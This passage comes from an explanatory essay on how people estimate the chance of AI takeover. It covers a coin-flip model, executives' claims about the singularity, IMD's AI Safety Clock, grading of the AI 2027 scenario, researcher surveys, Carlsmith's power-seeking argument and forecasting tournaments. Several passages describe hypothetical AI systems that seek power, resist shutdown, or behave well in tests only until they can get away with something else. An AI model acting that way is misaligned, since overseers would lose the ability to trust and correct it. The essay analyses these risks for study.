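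The chance of reaching 10 first is exactly 20%. A fair coin doesn't change the counter's average position, so over many games the average final position must still be 2. Every game ends at 0 or 10. If P is the share that end at 10, then

10 × P + 0 × (1 − P) = 2, so P = 0.2.

With a biased coin the two numbers come apart. Let p be the chance of a forward move, q = 1 − p the chance of a backward move, and r = q/p. The chance of reaching 10 first from square k is then

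P(k) = (1 − r^k) / (1 − r^10).

To see why, note that the chance from any square is an average of the chances from its two neighbours, weighted by how likely the counter is to move to each:

P(k) = p × P(k + 1) + q × P(k − 1).

Rearranging this gives

P(k + 1) − P(k) = r × [P(k) − P(k − 1)].

Each square forward adds r times as much to the chance of takeover as the square before it. The chance is 0 at square 0 and 1 at square 10, so the ten additions must sum to 1. The chance from square 2 is the first two additions' share of that total, which is (1 + r) / (1 + r + r² + … + r^9). The formula above is a shorter way to write this. When the coin is fair, r is 1, all the additions are equal, and the chance from square k is k/10.

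If p is 0.6, r is 2/3 and the early squares add the most to the chance of reaching square 10, so a counter on square 2 already has a 57% chance. If p is 0.4, r is 1.5 and the last few squares add most of the chance, so the same counter has only a 2% chance.

| Starting square | Chance of takeover if p = 0.4 | If p = 0.5 | If p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 10% | 34% |
| 2 | 2% | 20% | 57% |
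| 5 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 8 | 43% | 80% | 98% |

Two people can therefore agree that takeover is 20% of the way along and still disagree greatly about whether it will happen. One may think governments and companies usually correct their mistakes, while the other thinks competition usually stops them from doing so. Someone who thinks the world is on square 8 and p is 0.4 should be less worried than someone who thinks it is on square 2 and p is 0.6.

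Real events wouldn't follow these rules very closely. The chance of moving forward might rise as AI systems got better at resisting correction, or fall after a frightening accident. The game also assumes that people can avert takeover for good. If they can't, and the counter returns to square 1 whenever it reaches 0, it is certain to reach 10 eventually. With p at 0.4, this takes about 625 turns on average, so people would have a long time to change the rules.

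### What executives have said about the singularity

When executives say how far along the world is, they are usually talking about the singularity, not takeover. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* defines the singularity as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Others use the word for the point when technology escapes human control, or for a merger of humans with AI. Kurzweil, who helped popularise the term, expects human-level AI around 2029 and the merger around 2045.

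Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has said that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The phrase means that we are near the beginning of the path, but it would fit 2% of the way about as well as 20%. It also doesn't imply that we will reach the singularity, since climbers in the foothills can turn back.

*Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. Taken literally, the metaphor implies that arrival is certain but not how far away it is, so it is closer to a claim of 100% probability than to a claim about progress. Altman's evidence was much weaker. He wrote that scientists were using AI to work faster, and called this a "larval version of recursive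 self-improvement", while acknowledging that it differed from an AI system rewriting its own code on its own. People could presumably have stopped using AI in this way, so it is hard to see why there was no going back.

Altman went further in July 2026, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expected the result to be "hugely positive", so he clearly wasn't announcing a takeover. Altman describes a gradual change that begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that each new ability could then count as another sign that the singularity has arrived. That makes the claim difficult to refute, at least until Altman specifies what a world outside the singularity would look like.

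Elon Musk has announced the singularity several times. In February 2026 he called a social network for AI agents its beginning (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). In July he wrote, "We are in the Singularity." On 22 November he wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (reproduced in Mark, 2026, *Elon Musk*). These statements are consistent if the singularity is a long period, but in that case its arrival doesn't show how much of the path to AI takeover remains.

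Musk had a remarkable new result to point to in November. Two days earlier, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, developed with Claude in about six weeks. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concluded that a threshold "has clearly been crossed", even though human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The proof is strong evidence of progress on a scale of mathematical ability, but weak evidence that people have handed over control, since Alpöge guided Claude through it.

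Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, distinguished these matters better than most. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Wang wrote, on the same day as Musk, that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". This is a claim about progress toward superintelligence. Wang also made a conditional claim about takeover, saying he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". After a backlash, he added that "this path is not inevitable". *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes him rejecting a "handover" of society to AI. These views are consistent, because the world could be nearly all the way to superintelligence and still have a good chance of avoiding takeover if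 people constrain how AI improves itself.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized the July statements because, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined "singularity". He also argued that the world hasn't reached it on any of the usual definitions, since people haven't merged with AI, they can still shut it off, and AI can't do everything that the best humans can. Marcus had made a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, about ten difficult tasks, and by his count AI could do at most two of them. On that checklist, AI was at most 20% of the way to matching the best people.

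Marcus wrote this before the autumn's results in mathematics, and his count may now be too low. But his complaint about definitions applies equally to Musk's November post. His point that people can shut AI off also still applies, because a proof in number theory doesn't change who controls the power supply. Being able to shut AI off today is a good reason to deny that takeover has happened, but a much weaker reason to call it unlikely.

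Marcus considers Hassabis's "foothills" the safer description. But he also argues that intelligence has many dimensions, and that AI has made a lot of progress on some and little on others. He doubts that there will be a single moment that later generations call the singularity. If he is right, even "foothills" is misleading, because it implies that progress follows a single path.

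## How are published measures of progress toward dangerous AI built, and what do they show?

The AI Overlord Index is one of several published measures of AI progress. IMD, a business school in Switzerland, runs a clock on which midnight stands for dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, compares real events with a scenario its members wrote in 2025. Other researchers score AI by how close it is to AGI. None of these measures has takeover as its endpoint, though a newspaper could print any of them next to the word "takeover".

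### The AI Safety Clock

On IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" could seriously harm humanity. IMD uses this term for autonomous AI systems that act without human oversight. An AI takeover would therefore be possible at midnight, but would not necessarily have happened.

IMD assesses AI on its sophistication (how well it reasons and solves problems), autonomy (how far it works without people) and execution (how much it can do in the physical world, for example through robots, power grids or weapons). IMD considers the combination important because even a sophisticated, autonomous system poses a limited risk if it can't carry out its plans. IMD also considers laws and companies' safety policies, and says that effective regulation could move the clock back.

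To set the clock, IMD uses software that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. Staff add their own research, and experts then assess this information. IMD argues that combining independent judgements from people with different expertise is safer than relying on one method. That is a reasonable case for consulting experts, but IMD's explanation of its method includes no formula for turning their judgements into minutes, so another team with the same news feeds would have to guess how far to move the hands.

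The reasons for each move are also mixed. When IMD (2026) moved the clock to 18 minutes before midnight in March, it pointed to four major AI models released within 25 days, the spread of AI agents through large companies, and the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic remove its safeguards for military use. The same account also covers chip sales, layoffs at the payments company Block, and the share of women's jobs at risk of automation. The Pentagon's demand is obviously connected to human control of AI, but the layoffs are much less so.

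IMD (2025) published the clock's first-year readings. The table adds the March 2026 reading, which IMD still showed in early September, and converts each reading into three percentages.

| Date | Clock | Minutes left | Share of the day gone | Share of the last hour gone | Share of the starting distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 23:31 | 29 | 97.99% | 52% | 0% |
| December 2024 | 23:34 | 26 | 98.19% | 57% | 10% |
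| February 2025 | 23:36 | 24 | 98.33% | 60% | 17% |
| September 2025 | 23:40 | 20 | 98.61% | 67% | 31% |
| March 2026 | 23:42 | 18 | 98.75% | 70% | 38% |

At 23:42, the clock has covered 11 of the 29 minutes that remained until midnight at its launch, or 38%. Counting from 00:00 gives 1,422 of the day's 1,440 minutes, or 98.75%, but the clock never stood at 00:00, and the earlier hours of the day don't correspond to anything in the history of AI. Someone could describe the same reading with the higher figure to alarm an audience or the lower one to calm it.

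Extrapolating from the clock is also difficult, because the result depends on how it is assumed to move. The clock moved 11 minutes closer to midnight in its first 18 months. It would reach midnight in about August 2028 if it continued at that rate, but would never reach it if it instead covered 38% of the remaining distance every 18 months. IMD presents the clock as a signal of trends, and compares predicting uncontrolled AGI to betting on a lottery without being sure that a ticket exists.

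IMD modelled its clock on the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists started at seven minutes to midnight in 1947 and had moved back to 17 minutes by 1991. As a share of the original seven minutes, that would be progress of minus 143% toward midnight, so it's probably better to treat both clocks as warnings than as measurements.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's measure involves much more calculation. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed story about the next few years. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. The story has two endings. In one, the race between companies and countries continues and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and a small committee of people stays in control.

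The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI. Its members' medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later, so they half expected real progress to be slower than in their story.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) concluded that the world was moving at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. For each numerical prediction, the group estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario. If the scenario has something happen after six months and it actually takes nine, the pace is 6/9, or about 67%.

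Some predictions were much more accurate than others. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and computing power grew mostly on schedule.

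To get a single figure, the group sorted its 15 predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group rejected those figures because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, and its members are much less sure about what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power than about how much companies will have. That seems a good reason, but the choice of average changes the figure at least as much as everything that happened between February and August.

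The same prediction can get different grades depending on which version of the forecast is used. METR measures AI's "time horizon" in coding, which is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long they take people. The time horizon at which AI succeeds 80% of the time was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasting group's model, but at only 66% of the pace on the group's originally published graph, which contained an error.

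The group can turn a pace into dates. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is roughly months 21 to 33 after publication. At 65% of the pace, those months become

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51,

or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and after allowing for this it moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

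In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the choice of measures and averages, and used 75% for their forecasts. AI progress may have sped up since February, but they had also changed how they measured it. They dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, where actual results had fallen far short, and about computing power in late 2025. They also began to estimate AI's effect on research separately for public models and for those that companies use internally.

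The forecasters' biggest miss in August was public awareness of AI, which had not risen in the survey they used. They suspected the survey was wrong, since AI seemed to them a much bigger topic than a year earlier. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader trusted the survey over their impression, arguing that forecasters mostly hear from people who already care about AI. One of the forecasters accepted a different objection, that public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Leaving it out would have raised the estimated pace.

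### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The most disputed category is how much AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. It matters more than the others because the story's jump to superintelligence depends on it. It scored far below them in both gradings, mainly because the group had overestimated the speedup in early 2025. The group wrote *AI 2027* before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The group later lowered its estimate for early 2025 so much that its new estimate for the end of that year was about the same as its original estimate for the beginning.

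Suppose a walker thinks she is at kilometre 5 and plans to reach kilometre 10 by lunch, but she is really at kilometre 2. By lunch she is at kilometre 6. Measured from where she thought she started, she has covered one of the five planned kilometres, or 20%, which correctly shows that she is well short of where she expected to be. But she has walked four kilometres, or 80% of the distance she planned, and that is a better guide to how fast she walks.

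AI Futures Project members have suggested that the grading may be too harsh for this reason, though they stress that the size of the speed-up is very uncertain. In August they kept the low score because reality was behind the story, but conceded that "pace" was not a natural word for it.

Three months later, results in the same category were very different. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7, or roughly 80% of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). That would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the story. Even in the most aggressive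 version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

They now expect that in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, AI will become good enough at research for a company to prefer it to an entire human research team. This is a large revision to base mainly on one report about one company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and how well the result carries over to messier work is uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

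METR had access that almost nobody else has, including internal performance data and interviews with about 15 employees. Its finding probably deserves more weight than the group's earlier guesses, which relied heavily on staff surveys. But much of the swing from far behind to five months ahead may come from better information about AI research, with only part of it coming from a change in the research itself.

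### Pace, distance and probability

A pace of 65% is easy to mistake for a statement that the world is 65% of the way to superintelligence, or to takeover. By mid-February 2026, about ten months had passed since the story began. At 65% of its pace, the world had lived through 6.5 months of a story that takes 33 months to reach superintelligence:

(10 × 0.65) / 33 ≈ 0.20.

When the pace was 65%, the distance covered was about 20%. By mid-August, with the pace at 75%, the distance was (16 × 0.75) / 33, or about 36%. Even if the pace had fallen to 50%, the distance would have risen to about 24%. This calculation gives every month of the story equal weight, although far more happens in the last few months than in the first few.

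The pace also does not measure the probability of takeover. The story has two endings, and people lose control in only one of them. Both endings share the same events until late 2027, so if the real world matched the story exactly until then, the pace would be 100% whichever ending was coming.

### Scores for progress toward AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale for measuring AGI itself. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. It bases its choice of what to test on a theory of human intelligence that underlies many IQ tests.

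The scale has ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, processing images, processing sound, and speed. Each is worth 10 points, so a system with the full range of abilities would score 100%. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%.

A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% in early 2029, but the scores for individual domains make that projection look much less secure. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in seven domains, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. It did no better on speed or on retrieving memories, and both models scored 0 on storing new long-term memories. While that score stays at 0, the total can't go above 90%, even with full marks in every other domain. Much more capable models have come out since GPT-5, so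 its score is now mainly useful for showing how the scale works.

Giving every domain the same weight is simple and easy to check, but it assumes that strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the total score. A system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. If the score depended entirely on the weakest domain, GPT-5 would have scored 0%. For many jobs, the right measure is presumably somewhere between the two, since companies can partly make up for a model's poor memory by having it reread its old notes.

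Alan Thompson, an Australian consultant who writes about AI, publishes a "conservative countdown to AGI" and raises the percentage when he judges that a new development deserves it. The countdown was already above 90% when Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 57%, even though Thompson's definition of AGI is in one respect more demanding. It includes acting in the physical world through a robot body, which their ten domains leave out. His percentage is higher because he decides for himself how much each development is worth, and he publishes no subtotals for readers to check.

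Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "self-sustaining AI", which could keep itself running indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. The AGI score does not measure those abilities, though they are closer to what a takeover would require.

### Motives and safeguards

Two worlds could have the same clock, pace and AGI score but very different chances of AI takeover. Suppose both have identical AI products, robots, company revenues and laws, which determine all these measures. In one world, the AI systems do what people want and stop when told to. In the other, takeover is much more likely because the systems behave well only until they have a good chance of getting away with something else.

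IMD's clock does account for safeguards such as new laws and company policies. But a law that requires human oversight doesn't guarantee that the oversight works. IMD acknowledges that the person overseeing the AI may make mistakes, be biased or trust it too much.

The AI Futures Project's August grading also considered security. In the story, OpenBrain has by then protected itself against major criminal groups and disgruntled employees. The AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI did not deserve the same security rating, because they were not yet secure against their own AI agents. Security is more relevant to takeover than OpenAI's valuation is, but the group did not score it numerically, so it did not affect the 75%.

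Motives are even harder to grade. In the AI 2027 story, OpenBrain's researchers can't tell whether their model is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things they can check. Real researchers can catch a model lying or evading instructions in a test long before any disaster, so a reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* went a little too far in complaining that benchmarks and revenue get rigorous grades while nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong". Failing such a test is good evidence of a problem, but passing it is weaker evidence of safety, because a system waiting for a better opportunity would also try to pass.

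## Where do experts' percentages come from, and why do they differ?

No published measure of AI progress yields a probability of takeover, so experts get their percentages in other ways. Many just guess when surveyed. Others divide the catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities of each step, and some have argued about the risk for months in forecasting tournaments. Their answers range from less than 1% to more than 75%.

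### Surveys of AI researchers

The most quoted survey is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 it wrote to people who had published the year before in six leading AI conferences and journals. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. The answers are three years old and some already look dated. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but Claude had helped to solve such a problem by November 2026.

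Each respondent got one of three questions at random. All three questions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or time period specified.

| Cause and period | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
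| "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The question about control is the closest to AI takeover. It received higher answers than the first question, though it should have received lower ones, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could ruin humanity. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, which is more than chance would easily produce. People probably judge a catastrophe more likely when the question describes how it would happen.

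The means are far above the medians because nobody can answer less than 0%, while a few people answer 50% or more. Suppose that ten people give these answers, in per cent:

(0 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 10 + 30 + 80) / 10 = 14.4.

Their median is 5% and their mean is 14.4%, as in the survey's third question. The two most worried people contribute 110 of the 144 points. If the last person had said 40% instead of 80%, the mean would have dropped to 10.4% and the median would have stayed the same. Newspapers that report 5% are giving the middle researcher's estimate, while the 14% figure comes mostly from a worried minority. Still, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the risk at 10% or higher.

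It is less clear what the respondents were worried about. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which answers criticisms of the survey, concedes that they may have put much of their probability on disempowerment and other very bad outcomes, and little on literal extinction. The common summary "researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" is therefore a poor one.

The median's stability is also puzzling. When asked about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median researcher gave "extremely bad" outcomes a 5% chance in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Yet in 2022 researchers gave such AI an even chance of being feasible by 2060, and in 2023 they gave it an even chance by 2047. Perhaps they think the danger doesn't depend much on the date, or perhaps people just write 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

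Another study provides some evidence for the second explanation. College graduates who were asked for a percentage gave a median of 5% for the risk that AI wipes out humanity. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who believed in a one-in-a-million risk would presumably enter 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as an attempt to express a tiny risk. That seems right for the higher answers, but it doesn't show that researchers who say 5% could distinguish it from 2%.

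### What non-response could do

About half of the respondents gave 5% or more, but they make up only about 7.5% of the researchers who received the survey. If 40% of those who didn't reply would also have given 5% or more, the share among all researchers would be

0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.415,

or about 42%, and the true median would be below 5%. A fairly small difference between people who answer surveys and people who don't would therefore be enough to change the headline. The difference could also go the other way. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than average, and those who did reply tended to see more risk.

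A common concern is that worried researchers were more willing to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents $50 and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, so very few quit when they saw the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else.

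This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the result. It is weaker evidence about researchers who ignore such surveys because they consider the forecasts worthless, since indifferent people who spend 15 minutes on a survey may differ from those who don't respond. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons in 2024, only about a dozen replied, and two said they disliked the likely consequences of the research.

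Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has grown more concerned about AI. Critics of the movement say that speculation about the future distracts people from harm AI already does, such as discrimination. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to effective altruism, paid for part of the survey. That is a reason to check the method, but the survey also covered nearer-term problems. Respondents were most concerned about false information such as deepfakes, which 86% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

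Surveys of other researchers have given different results. In a 2019 survey of 524 researchers, the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 2%. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

### Multiplying premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at Open Philanthropy, shows every step behind its estimate, unlike a survey answer. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and the probability given to each assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

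| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI that beats the best humans at important tasks, makes plans and understands the value of power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
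| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The inputs are guesses, and Carlsmith called the 5% estimate "highly-unstable". By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Moderate changes to the inputs could have produced that increase, since raising just the two 40% figures to 60% would bring the total to 11.6%.

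Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put his own numbers into the same premises before looking at Carlsmith's. The Alignment Newsletter gives his result as 3%, though he thought he had set one premise too low and would now say about 4%. Nate Soares ended up somewhere else entirely. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021), he agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that number much too low. Soares used only three steps, giving 85% to the arrival of such systems, 95% to alignment being hard enough to matter, and 95% to catastrophe given both:

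0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

The gap is partly due to Soares being more pessimistic than Carlsmith about nearly everything. Critics of long chains think the number of steps also contributes, because splitting an event into enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely. They call this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People rarely feel justified in saying 99% about anything in the future, so they give even a near-certain step about 90%, and six such steps multiply to 53%.

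A less obvious problem is that people find it hard to assume that the earlier premises really are true. Imagine two safeguards against a dangerous AI system. In half of all possible futures, companies are racing each other and each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing. In the other half nobody is racing, and each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, each safeguard fails half the time, so a careless forecaster multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and gets 25%. The right answer is

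0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41.

If the first safeguard has failed, companies are probably racing, so the second's chance of failure rises from 50% to 82%. Forecasters who forget this will underestimate the risk, even if they correctly estimate each safeguard's chance of failure on its own.

A chain of premises also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's premises leave out, for example, catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse AI, so his final figure is at most an estimate of one kind of risk.

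Carlsmith accepts that the multiple-stage fallacy is a concern. But in a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that leaving a claim whole is also risky, because it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. He also added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and in terms of the chance that each premise is false. Comparing a person's estimates across these versions seems the best available test of whether their opinion is stable. Someone who gets 5% from six premises and 30% from three doesn't yet have a stable opinion, and averaging the two figures wouldn't give them one.

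### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reverse the usual question and ask how humanity could escape. They identify four ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that does want to destroy humanity.

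Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The chance of that is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. At 90% each, it is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. At 10% each, it is 0.9^4, or about 66%.

The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is thus 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in the chance of survival, but the optimist's estimate of that is only about three times the pessimist's (99.99% against 34%). They are still right that reasonable-looking disagreements about each step can compound into an enormous disagreement about the overall probability.

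They think the risk is at least 5%, and they argue for this by showing how confident an optimist must be to go lower. Someone who gives the first two escape routes a combined 80% chance of working must be more than 75% confident that, if both fail, the AI's goals or human oversight will save everyone, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Criticising other people's disaster scenarios may not be enough to justify that confidence.

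Turning the question round doesn't avoid the problem with long chains. Destruction requires every escape route to fail, so each extra route lowers its estimated probability. A fifth route with a 50% chance of working would cut the estimate from 6.25% to about 3%, and Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more than four.

The result also can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's, because it covers a few thousand years, whereas his ends in 2070. Even good oversight may not be enough over such a long time, since a risk of 1% per century would give about a 26% chance of disaster within 3,000 years (1 − 0.99^30). The definition of destruction is different too. It includes a loss of personal autonomy but excludes cases where AI rules politically and leaves people free in their private lives, which would be takeovers by the definition used here.

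### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better forecasts, held an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting the near future (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). From June to October they made forecasts, explained them and tried to change one another's minds.

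According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction from any cause a 6% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The relative gap was wider for extinction caused by AI, to which the median AI expert gave 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. The median AI expert also gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with about 2% for the median superforecaster.

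Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, so their medians are imprecise. Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' median of 3%, compared with 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median. The organisers had also given everyone a list of seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. This may have pulled answers toward 5%, although the superforecasters saw the same list and apparently were not swayed by it.

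Neither side changed its estimates much after four months of argument, with prizes for being persuasive. The institute then ran a smaller study with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. In its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group, all experts, and 0.12% in the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters. Again, neither group moved much toward the other's view.

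Participants in the smaller study looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. But the two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The concerned group saw a 40% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. So the sceptics accepted that AI could be dangerous, but mainly doubted that the worst would happen this century.

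### The institute's newer panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched a regular panel in November 2025 with 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports what they thought in May and June 2026, and it is the most recent large set of expert estimates. The median expert's chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

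| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Much of the apparent disagreement about danger could therefore be disagreement about the speed of AI progress. Two experts who both accept this table would give very different overall probabilities if one was sure progress would be slow and the other was sure it would be rapid. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's own research, so the row for slow progress may not stay relevant for long.

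Calculating a single total requires the probability of each scenario. An early question from the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute at first reported the answers as probabilities in *Introducing LEAP*, but corrected this after a blogger called titotal pointed out the mistake.

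The panel also asked about the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put it at 70%, experts at 62% and the public at 35%. This makes it hard to attribute superforecasters' low extinction figures in the 2022 tournament to their not taking AI seriously. In their written reasons, some panellists expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a much larger one could happen. Others evidently had less faith in governments, a political disagreement that knowing more about neural networks wouldn't settle.

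### Does knowing more make experts more worried?

The result also depends on which experts are asked. In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only summit for leaders in existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause. People who think the risk is negligible rarely spend their careers on it, so a high figure from this group is unsurprising. Dismissing the figure for that reason would be unfair, because these people have also spent the most time on the arguments.

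In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for a connection between what AI experts know about safety research and how worried they are. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field also attended.

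Many of the experts knew little about the field's basic ideas. One of these is instrumental convergence, the technical name for the idea that things like money and power help with nearly any goal. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Just 21% knew it at least fairly well. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which is not what the detailed results show.)

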